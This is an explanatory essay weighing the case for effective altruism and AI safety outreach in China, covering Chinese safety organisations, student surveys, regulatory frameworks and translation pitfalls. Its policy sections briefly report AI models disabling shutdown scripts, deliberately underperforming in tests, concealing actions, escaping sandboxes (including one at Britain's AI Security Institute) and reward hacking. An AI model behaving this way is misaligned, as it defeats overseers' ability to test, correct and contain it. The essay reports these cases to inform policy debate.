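# Outreach on effective altruism and AI safety in China: the arguments for and against

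## What outreach in China means and how the question arose

Effective altruism (EA) is a set of ideas and a movement about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members compare causes as different as global poverty, factory farming and nuclear war, and try to direct money and careers to where they will achieve the most. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. The Chinese word for safety, anquan (安全), also means "security", so a Chinese reader may take the phrase to cover cybersecurity as well as harmful behaviour by AI systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the term in his book *The Precipice*, where it covers an irreversible collapse of civilisation as well as extinction (McNicoll, 2021, *Toby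 Ord The Precipice*).

Many effective altruists regard AI as the largest existential risk of this century, so effective altruism and AI safety share people, donors and websites. Since 2018, people in both fields have disagreed about whether to promote their ideas in China, which audiences to address, and who should do it.

### Why Chinese developers and officials matter

The case for caring about China starts with an economic problem. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats protection from AI catastrophe as a global public good. A country that slows its own AI work to make it safer bears all the losses from doing so, while everyone on earth benefits, so each country tends to do too little. Competition makes this worse, because a developer who expects large gains from being first and sees a rival close behind has a reason to skip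 precautions. People in the field call this pressure race dynamics.

China is one of the few countries where choices about AI development have worldwide effects. 80,000 Hours estimates that the Chinese government's spending on AI research is of the same order of magnitude as the American government's. If a Chinese company trained a system that its staff could not control, careful testing in California would offer little protection. It therefore matters whether engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou think loss of control is a real possibility, whether their managers would delay a product over it, and whether officials would force them to.

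Officials may also be easier to reach through researchers in China than in the United States or Britain. Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some tie to the government, which gives their staff a more direct route into policy. On this view, contact with a single well-placed professor can be very valuable. Few people from outside China were trying to make such contacts. 80,000 Hours estimated that, as of 2021, only around 100 people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between China and the West over AI.

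### The kinds of outreach

The broadest kind is mass outreach to the general public through articles, websites, social media and popular translations. Journalists and officials may read it too. It is also the hardest kind to take back, because web pages and press articles stay up for years and first impressions are difficult to change. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, called this problem "lock-in" in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018).

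At least one group in China has tried a modest version. Its members described the plan anonymously in *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, a page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. They publish EA material in Chinese, adapting its content and delivery to local readers, and then build in-person communities from those readers. They asked for $70,000 and raised $3,934. In their final report, on Manifund's *ChineseEA Communities* page, they say they held more than ten events with a typical attendance of 50. They keep their name off foreign platforms because of "domestic optics", but say they are open about the project on Chinese ones.

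A translated book reaches fewer people, but they spend several hours with the argument. A Chinese publisher usually buys the rights and hires the translator, so the foreign author has limited control over the wording. Native speakers can advise on the translation, as 80,000 Hours says they did for the Chinese editions of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, both books about advanced AI. A badly chosen term remains in the copies already sold and the reviews that repeated it, even if a new edition corrects it.

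Student and local groups work with a few dozen people at most. *Retrospective Case Study of Community Building Landscape in China* (2024), by an organiser who signs as Arghya, is the fullest public account of one. It describes a fellowship at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese and American university, where participants met weekly for eight weeks to discuss set readings. The advertising left out explicit EA terms. Twelve people took part in the final semester and nine of them attended every meeting. About three went on to EA conferences, around four took a trial or full pledge to give away part of their income, and one was strongly considering a career in AI safety. Arghya warns that the exit survey went out after the school year had ended and drew few replies. Misunderstandings in a group this small are fairly easy to correct, because a discussion leader hears them the same week. Such a group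 is also easy to close, although the organisers cannot undo their own association with it.

Funding technical research is also a form of outreach, but it offers people jobs rather than arguments. It is aimed at graduate students, professors and engineers who might work on alignment (making a system pursue the aims its developers intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). People in the movement call this funding, along with training and professional networks, field-building. A funder can easily end its commitment by not renewing a grant, but any results already published will remain public.

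Targeted outreach is person-to-person contact with a small number of researchers, officials, students or company staff. Its core is private contact with experts. A misunderstanding in a private conversation can be corrected in the next one, and it doesn't remain on a website. Closed online communities serve a similar purpose for people who are already convinced. The Tianxia Forum, for example, asks applicants for about 20 hours of prior engagement with existential risk and related research. They must also speak moderately fluent Mandarin or spend at least a fifth of their working time on China.

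Expert dialogues, which diplomats call track-two dialogues, bring together scientists and policy specialists from several countries who do not speak for their governments. 80,000 Hours reports that at one such meeting in Shanghai in 2025, leading Chinese AI scientists and foreign colleagues agreed that some existing systems show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Few people attend these meetings, but the joint statements are public and signed.

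Talks between governments have the fewest participants, all of them officials with instructions. Private groups can suggest topics or brief a delegation beforehand, but they do not take part. Despite the small audience, a public agreement from these talks is harder to undo than a scientist's poor choice of words at a dinner, because a government that abandons it faces diplomatic consequences.

### The Chinese organisations

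Six bodies come up again and again in discussions of AI safety in China.

- Concordia AI (安远, Anyuan) is a social enterprise for AI safety and governance with offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile of its founder.
- The Beijing Academy of AI, set up in late 2018, is a research institute whose conferences have promoted international coordination on safety. It is subject to US trade restrictions.
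- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a major research lab that publishes safety work on frontier systems, the most capable models of the day.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a research body led by Yi Zeng, who also sits on a national AI governance committee.
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance studies policy. Its honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.
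- The China AI Safety and Development Association links universities, companies and think tanks. English versions of the name vary: 80,000 Hours puts "Development" before "Safety", and dates the association to 2024.

### From the 2018 advice to the 2026 talks

The debate began in early 2018. That February, 80,000 Hours published *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, which urged people in the movement to become China specialists. Todd announced the new career path on the EA Forum on 1 March and posted the warning about translation four days later, according to the forum's *China* page. The guide called for at least ten people who knew the country well, each with three or more years of study or residence. It advised against building a broad-based EA community there, chiefly because a bad first message would be hard to correct. A small community already existed,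 with a WeChat group of around 100 members and local meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei.

Book translations went ahead over the following years. CITIC published *Human Compatible* as *AI新生*, and *The Precipice* appeared as *危崖*. Both were out by 28 August 2022, when a forum account named gpcn wrote that the growing circle of people with China-related careers had helped. The post still advised against "broad-based, low-fidelity outreach", but reported that some people were planning more translations. Hunan Science & Technology Press later published Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which won a Chinese prize for imported books in August 2024, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley announced in *“The Alignment Problem” Wins Xingdu Book Award* (2024).

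Local groups had a harder time. The NYU Shanghai fellowship began in September 2022, ran for two semesters and then paused indefinitely after trouble getting official approval. In February 2023, a forum user looking for active chapters found a page listing Asian groups, none of them in China. One reply to *Question about contacting EAs in China* (2023) recommended going through personal connections. Another said, somewhat sarcastically, that Todd's caution had delayed most translation efforts "for many years". People kept trying, and the EA Forum lists a July 2023 call for co-organisers of an awareness group and a July 2024 post about EA clubs for international high school students.

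The domestic safety field developed differently, and it started small. The early forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* describes online forums used mostly by expatriates and people outside China, who wrote largely in English. It identifies Concordia AI as the only significant safety group. Only one team was doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything out of pocket.

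That description is now out of date. China's first comprehensive rules for generative AI came into force in 2023, with mandatory security assessments. In October of that year, Concordia AI published a report on the state of AI safety in the country. The second version of the national AI governance framework, from 2025, lists loss of human control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as serious threats. 80,000 Hours now directs job-seekers to safety researchers at Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, as well as to the institutes above. Most large Chinese AI companies on its list have done at least some work relevant to safety, though 80,000 Hours also warns that a job at one of them could simply speed up AI development.

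Governments were the last to get involved. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session was part of trade consultations that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, the two sides agreed on a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

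### Promoting EA and promoting AI safety

"Outreach in China" has referred to two proposals, and some people have backed both. The first is to spread effective altruism (EA) as a movement. This means asking Chinese students or donors to adopt a general method for choosing among good causes, and it usually introduces foreign vocabulary and ties to foreign institutions. The second is to spread concern about AI risk, which may only involve asking an engineer to test a model for dangerous behaviour before release, or an official to require the test. They can agree out of professional caution or concern for national security without having heard of EA.

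Some projects fall between the two. *Human Compatible* is a computer scientist's book about keeping machines under control, and a reader can accept all of it and remain indifferent to EA. *The Precipice* covers AI as one danger among several and argues that putting humanity's long-run survival first is a moral priority, which is much closer to EA's own outlook. The Tianxia Forum asks applicants to know about both existential risk and "global priorities research", an academic field that came directly out of EA and studies which problems matter most.

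EA and AI safety have also developed differently in China since 2018. Chinese laboratories and state bodies now work on AI safety under their own names, while the publicly documented EA groups are small, and the best-documented one has stopped meeting. The growth of the safety field is therefore poor evidence that EA would be welcome in China, and the end of a student fellowship in Shanghai is weak evidence of whether a laboratory in Beijing would want to compare testing methods with foreign scientists. The 2018 warnings were about translating and promoting effective altruism. Other people later extended them to AI safety, arguing that its ideas are just as easy to garble in a short article.

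## How outreach could reduce risk, and what the record shows

Supporters of AI safety outreach in China usually have a sequence of steps in mind. A Chinese researcher or official talks to someone who takes loss of control seriously, or reads a book about it, and comes to believe the danger is real. Those convinced start research projects, and some persuade their companies to test for the danger. Officials draw on that research and experience when they write rules. Once China has its own rules and testers, its diplomats can negotiate limits with the United States that both sides can check.

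80,000 Hours thinks this work is worth a career for some people. Besides the public-goods problem, it argues that the United States and China are unlikely to coordinate on AI unless somebody works at it. Power transition theory, a contested idea in international relations, predicts conflict when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the dominant one, and the two governments also disagree about values and about legitimate uses of technology. But the charity sees growing interest in AI safety among Chinese experts and officials. It concludes that the problem is "somewhat tractable", though it is highly uncertain about how tractable. It also thinks the career has a good fallback, since someone who has learned Chinese and built up contacts can use both on other problems if the AI work fails.

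The charity's remaining reason is that so few people do this work. In 2021 it estimated the number at around 100, guessing that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that fewer than a tenth of those worked on coordination between China and the West. The estimate leaves out technical researchers, so it can't be used to judge the size of China's own safety field.

Even so, 80,000 Hours expects most people who take this path to achieve little. It names four conditions for a large impact. The person has to be in a position to influence key decisions when AI is advanced enough for those decisions to matter. They need the judgement and expertise to push the decisions in a good direction, which is hard because nobody knows in advance what expertise will be needed. Advanced AI has to have major potential downsides or upsides. And the coordination problem has to be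 solvable, but not so easy that it would have been solved anyway. The charity thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that all four will hold, but recommends the path because the impact could be very large if they do.

The same arithmetic that applies to one person's career applies to the route from contact to an agreement. That route has four steps: contact changes beliefs, beliefs change research and company practice, practice changes policy, and policy leads to an agreement. If each step had a 50% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of all four happening would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%. Other assumed probabilities would give very different answers.

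| Chance of each link (illustrative) | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 50% for three links, 10% for the fourth | 1% |

This calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, it treats the links as independent, but a single event could strengthen all of them. A serious accident with an AI system, for example, would probably alarm researchers, companies and governments at about the same time. Second, it counts anything short of an international agreement as failure, but a laboratory in Shanghai that catches a dangerous model before release reduces the risk to everyone, even without an agreement.

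Promoting effective altruism adds a step at the start, because a student who joins the movement still has to choose AI over global health or farm animals. If the chance of that is also one half, the overall chance of success falls from 6% to 3%. Someone who chooses global health may still do a great deal of good, but promoting EA is a less direct way to get a model tested in Beijing. Almost all the evidence on the four links is about AI safety.

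### Whether contact changes beliefs

Some senior Chinese scientists have taken up ideas from abroad. An article by the computer scientists Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues drew on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. Yi Zeng signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and that year's statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In a 2024 interview, he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. Andrew Yao, another prominent computer scientist, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

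The quotations from Zeng and Yao appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on AI risk. MIRI picked them to show that China wants to coordinate, so they aren't evidence of how common such views are, but they do show that people in important posts hold them. A citation of Bostrom's book doesn't prove that it changed anybody's mind, since authors also cite books they already agree with.

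Surveys give a better idea of what is typical. The most detailed is Nick Corvino and Boshen Li's *Survey* (2024), which covers 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Corvino and Li recruited the students in April 2024 through online boards open only to current students, and paid each 3 to 20 yuan. Only 17.3% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and 63.7% disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI last in a similar poll, but they were more worried about it. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 US adults, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction.

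The students' views on policy were much closer to what a safety campaigner would want. Some 85.3% thought the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7% thought it would. A six-month worldwide pause on large systems had less support, with 35.2% for it and 43.3% against. So many students who doubt that AI could kill everyone still want regulation and cooperation with the United States. Outreach workers may not need to persuade this audience that AI could cause extinction.

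Corvino and Li are cautious about how much the results show. The respondents were students at China's two most elite universities. They gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have discouraged frank answers, and the two most encouraging results match government policy. The survey also predates the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, which changed how people in China talked about AI.

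Corvino and Li also report two surveys by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group run by Yi Zeng. In one, 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and another 5.7% wanted to pause all research on large models. But 90.8% supported making an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for large models used in social services. In the other survey, of students and scholars in AI-related fields, about 76% believed that "strong AI", a loose term for human-level AI and beyond, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050.

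The Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than almost any other. In a 2022 poll by the survey company Ipsos, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, against 35% of Americans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites more recent figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the Chinese share above 85% and the American share below 45%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share across all the countries in its data rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but that anxiety grew as well. *China's Last Bus* argues that the Chinese optimism may be misleading, because optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

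None of these surveys compares people who have met foreign safety researchers with people who have not. The closest thing to a direct test is the NYU Shanghai fellowship, which produced one likely recruit to AI safety. So contact can change individual people's minds, including those of important people, but nobody has measured how often it does. The case for reaching a mass audience is even weaker, because China's public has heard a lot about AI over the past few years and has stayed optimistic.

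### Research and company practice

Chinese safety research has grown quickly. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over the preceding six months and identified 11 key research groups. Concordia's July 2026 edition gives 57 papers for April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is roughly four times as many papers a month as in the 2024 report, but the comparison is imprecise because the early figure is a six-month average and the later ones are single months. Of the 28 groups, 20 are at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

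A professor can publish on deception in language models without any company changing how it works, so papers are easier to achieve than changes at companies. The best evidence on companies is an October 2026 study by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, described in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The study covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (about 1%) had results published at or before launch.

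The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. They averaged 95 releases each, which suggests that many were minor versions that nobody would test separately. Companies may also test in private. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek reportedly runs internal evaluations for frontier risks and doesn't publish them. But private tests don't help much with the later steps toward an agreement. A regulator can demand to see them, but foreign governments and outside scientists can't tell whether they were any good, or whether they took place.

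Companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that included testing their models for safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Channing Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, considers the companies' safety work real. In Lee's account, though, Chinese developers worry more from day to day about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which can lose them future business, than about a catastrophe that may be years away.

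Tests of the models have had mixed results. Concordia AI, which runs its own evaluations of frontier models, reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. That August, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which adds that American models have evaded controls too.

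The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter. Concordia's October newsletters also mention a new safety department at ByteDance and work at DeepSeek on "reward hacking", where a model scores well on the measure of success without doing the task.

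Law can change what these companies do much faster than persuasion does. On 15 July 2026, new rules on human-like chatbots came into force, and any platform hosting such bots with more than 100,000 monthly users now has to file a security assessment. Before the deadline, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users build their own companions, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Nobody had to convince them that companion bots were dangerous. In this case policy changed practice, while supporters of outreach usually describe the reverse. This suggests that one regulator who wants models tested for loss of control could achieve more than many sympathetic engineers.

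### Policy on loss of control

The 2023 rules for generative AI also made companies file their algorithms with the state. Loss of control entered official documents a year later, in a series of frameworks drafted under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. The first, from September 2024, said that a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and seeks power could not be ruled out, according to The Straits Times. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario and introduced a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

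The third version, published in September 2026, is more concrete. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with research institutes and companies. In the preface, the drafters write that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction will outrun human foresight and control. Citing industry reports, they write in a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour that some models have altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a shutdown command, that others have noticed they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, and that others have broken out of a test environment and intruded into real systems. The drafters also promise to study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

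A safety researcher in London or San Francisco could have written most of that box. But the same committee calls promoting AI innovation and development its "first priority", in a paragraph that also asks for equal weight on development and security. The frameworks also aren't binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted this about the 2025 version but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. China has since moved somewhat in that direction. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A Chinese foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that work on broader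 AI legislation was speeding up.

The evidence is mixed on whether researchers brought this about. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained the 2025 framework on the regulator's own website. China Daily reported that Wang called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" and gave the framework's aims as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Scientists who worry about survival are evidently close enough to the regulator to interpret its documents for the public. However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that has become much more cautious about AI rules, while academics debate intensely with apparently limited influence on policy. In a separate report, the state-affiliated think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control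 as a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely in the near term.

Concern about losing control of AI has reached the top of the Chinese Communist Party. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI advances at "a staggering speed" and that governments must keep refining measures to prevent loss of control. In September, after several American AI executives had called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Later that month, Xi and Donald Trump set up a standing dialogue, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments agreed to talk about the risks, but not to slow development or change how any model is trained, tested or released.

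### What anquan covers

The Chinese word anquan means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI anquan may be concerned about chatbots that criticise the Communist Party as well as runaway models and cybersecurity. The English version of the 17 companies' December 2024 pledge uses "AI safety and security" where the Chinese version uses only anquan. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in the pledge "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that China cares about the same safety risks.

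Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks they were reading too much into it. He points to the technical standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which any model must meet to launch legally in China. Developers must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly, and guard against 31 listed risks. Some of these risks match international practice, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and social stability. A set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

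Colville also tested three Chinese chatbots by asking them, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes, an innocent question that falls under "undermining national unity" in the samples. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock statements about the government's hard work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's recommended some programmes, mixed with praise for official ones. Under the CAC's standards, the first two answers are the safe ones, so a foreign researcher who praises a Chinese lab for its thorough safety testing could be praising it for producing answers like these.

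Others have reached similar conclusions since. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a July 2026 study by two research groups, which found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Lee thinks Americans debate safety versus speed, while the main Chinese debate is control versus speed. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six kinds of AI risk. The first was hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest, and the remedies included stronger party leadership and more domestic technology. TC260's latest framework lists foreign export controls on chips and software among its safety risks.

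This is a strong argument against taking the word anquan at face value, but a weaker one for the claim that loss of control is only a cover for censorship. TC260 included models that sabotage their own shutdown scripts and models that do badly in tests on purpose, neither of which a censor needs to mention. The better reading is that China has both concerns but much stronger rules on political content. It regulates that content through a compulsory filing system and a question bank of prescribed size, while for loss of control it has a principle, a non-binding framework and some guidelines for agents. An outreach worker who wants to know which concern a Chinese colleague is talking about can ask what a model would have to do to fail an anquan test.

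The statements may also be partly for show. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that China's leaders now have more reason to show that they share international concerns, because they want to lead on AI and sell it abroad. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes that "controllability" has long been a theme in Chinese AI policy and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's explicit mention of AI "loss of control" was new, Arcesati writes, but it isn't clear that the leaders mean misalignment as safety researchers understand it. TC260 did list inadequate alignment during training as a risk in the September framework,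 but it is a technical committee, and Xi may mean something broader.

### How much of the change outreach caused

Between 2018 and 2026, Chinese scientists, companies and officials moved a long way towards what supporters of outreach had hoped for. Several things other than outreach also happened in those years and could explain most of the change.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and China's rules for generative AI were in force within a year. A government that has censored the internet for decades had obvious reasons to regulate software that generates text, with or without outreach about existential risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China put more weight on AI as a source of economic growth and also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. Lu explains the second change by saying that officials regarded the dangers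 of frontier systems as distant while Chinese models lagged behind, and took more interest once Chinese companies were building such systems.

Security politics also played a part. The Straits Times reports that Chen Yixin, in an essay, named advanced American models as a serious threat to China's critical infrastructure. That is a reason to care about AI risk that did not depend on safety campaigners. State bodies are also far better than any foreign charity at reaching the public. In March 2026, the Ministry of State Security published guidance on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, under the title "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The phrase passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. When TC260 wanted examples of models that resist shutdown, it could take them from published reports without talking to foreign researchers.

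Still, there are some signs of foreign influence. Yi Zeng signed open letters that Americans had drafted, and Huang, Gao and colleagues read Bostrom. Two Chinese scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and another Carnegie researcher, Matt Sheehan, also gave input on the March 2025 standards, according to the China Media Project. In this case we can trace the whole path from foreign contact to input on the standards, yet the standards still put core socialist values at the top. Any influence the two scientists had on the other listed risks would be valuable, but nobody outside the process knows whether they had any, and it would be almost impossible to detect.

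The growth in research is hard to attribute for a different reason. Most of the key groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory produces a disproportionate share of the research. Corvino, who also wrote a 2026 essay on the field, describes independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. If foreign donors had built the field, more of it would probably be outside established institutions. Outreach may still have given some professors the idea for their first paper on the subject.

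This evidence suggests that outreach changed who in China worried about AI early on and what vocabulary they used, but that larger forces determined when the state took an interest. This judgement rests on timing and a handful of traceable people. It could change if, for example, someone who drafted the 2024 framework explained where its passage on self-copying AI came from.

The question of credit matters because outreach reduces risk only if it changes what would have happened anyway. In the earlier illustration, suppose that each of the four links has a 50% chance and a programme of private meetings raises the first, from contact to belief, to 60%. The chance of an agreement rises from 6.25% to 7.5%, a gain of 1.25 percentage points. Now suppose that the first link is already at 90% because of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the same programme raises it to 92%, with the other links unchanged.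 The gain is then only 0.25 points. The same effort would add much more on a link that is still weak. On the evidence from China, the weak links in late 2026 are companies that don't publish their tests and governments that have agreed only to talk.

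## How a first message can go wrong and be hard to correct

Outreach could do harm, because a clumsy introduction may put off people whom a better one would have won over. The calculations so far left out this risk and assumed that outreach, at worst, achieves nothing. Benjamin Todd warned of the risk in a March 2018 post that has shaped the debate about China ever since. He had lived in the country for almost a year and spoke basic Chinese. He had also helped to promote effective altruism in the West from its early days, and much of his argument comes from what went wrong there.

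### Why first impressions last

80,000 Hours became known early on for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The charity later said many times that this was usually not the best option, but Todd complained that many people still thought it was the main message. He used this as an example of lock-in, when a first public message sticks. He thought the risk was especially high in China because of censorship, and 80,000 Hours warned that blacklisting would be a nearly irreversible setback for an organisation.

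The best evidence for lock-in comes from Germany and Switzerland. A commenter on Todd's post described the experience of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had led the movement's work there. German readers could buy *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, and a book on the subject by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, but most of the more advanced material was only in English. Journalists kept asking about donations. The public came to see effective altruism as a way of choosing charities and as Singer's philosophy put into practice, so many articles about it quoted his views on infanticide. Even members who understood the ideas well found it hard to change this impression when they gave interviews.

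The commenter strongly agreed with Todd. But another reply described Germany as the most successful case of effective altruism spreading outside English, and the foundation's commenter accepted that this might be true but thought it should have gone better. So the German movement grew despite being misunderstood for years. The misunderstanding did harm, but much less than losing those years altogether would have.

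### Why Todd preferred a few committed people

Todd also doubted that mass outreach was a good way to spread effective altruism in any language. The ideas are complicated and short articles simplify them, whereas in a conversation the speaker soon notices when the listener has misunderstood. People in the movement use the word "fidelity" for how much of an idea is preserved when it is passed on.

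A 2023 interview with Singer shows how fidelity can fail. The interviewer, from a Peking University business school magazine, asked whether "third distribution" was effective altruism. The term is an official Chinese slogan for donations from the rich to the poor, which come after the market and the tax system have distributed income. Singer answered that ideally it would be, but that it depended on whether the rich used evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping. He added that rich people in China might do more good by giving abroad. The headline of PKU Financial Review's *Peter Singer* (2023) nevertheless has him saying "The Third Distribution Is Effective Altruism". It drops the condition, which was most of his answer, and presents effective altruism as a form of charity that suits government policy. Officials might well prefer that version, but it repeats the misunderstanding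 the Germans had struggled with.

Todd had a further reason to prefer small numbers. He suggested that a highly engaged person might put in ten times as much effort as a casual supporter, for example by donating 20% of their income instead of 2%, and might also work ten times as effectively, which together would give 100 times the impact. On these figures, a discussion group that produces one committed member does as much good as a campaign that produces 100 casual supporters.

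The two tens are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If both were three, one committed person would be worth nine casual ones. A campaign might also produce some committed people. Still, Todd's example of local groups is convincing, because one more dedicated volunteer can keep a group alive when several hundred people who come to an event and never help cannot. The argument is also strong for AI safety, where one engineer who runs a company's tests may matter more than thousands of worried newspaper readers.

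### Translating the terms

Todd thought people should wait longest before translating effective altruism into Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, while French was relatively safe. A good Chinese version would need people who wrote excellent Chinese and understood effective altruism in depth, and there were very few of them.

The first literal translation of "effective altruism" was 有效利他主义 (youxiao lita zhuyi), whose parts mean "effective", "benefiting others" and "-ism". 80,000 Hours objected that the word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, that the phrase sounded foreign, and that it sounded like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. The Chinese words for socialism and communism also end in zhuyi.

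One proposed translation of "existential risk" was 生存危机 (shengcun weiji), literally "survival crisis". It differs by one character from 生化危机 (shenghua weiji), the Chinese title of the zombie game series *Resident Evil*. A professor who wants colleagues to take human extinction seriously would avoid the phrase because of that association.

Examples can cause trouble as well as words. Many English introductions to effective altruism use the example of giving to charities in Africa, but international giving was much rarer in China, and foreign non-profits could not legally raise money there. One commenter passed on a Chinese screenwriter's view that American writers who are fluent in Mandarin often fail with Chinese audiences because they write about a battle between good and evil, while Chinese stories move from balance to imbalance and back. This is one person's opinion, reported second-hand,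 but it fits Todd's advice to write new material instead of translating, by imagining what Will MacAskill would have written if he were Chinese.

### Mozi instead of Singer

Todd and 80,000 Hours both suggested quoting Mozi instead of Singer. Mozi was a Chinese philosopher who wrote around 400 BC about 兼愛 (jian'ai), or universal concern. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would save a drowning child nearby should also help people far away. Chinese-language accounts of effective altruism still often start with Singer's argument. 商傳媒's *矽谷AI憂慮的哲學根源* (2026), a Taiwanese news article about Silicon Valley's fears of AI, traces effective altruism back to it and says the idea attracted wealthy donors.

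In a set of notes, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found many similarities between Mozi and modern effective altruists. Mozi listed the greatest harms in the world, looked for their common cause, and decided it was partiality. He held that killing a hundred people was a hundred times as bad as killing one. He told a follower to find out what each country most needed and work on that. He objected to musical performances at court, which he admitted were beautiful, because the money could have fed and clothed people.

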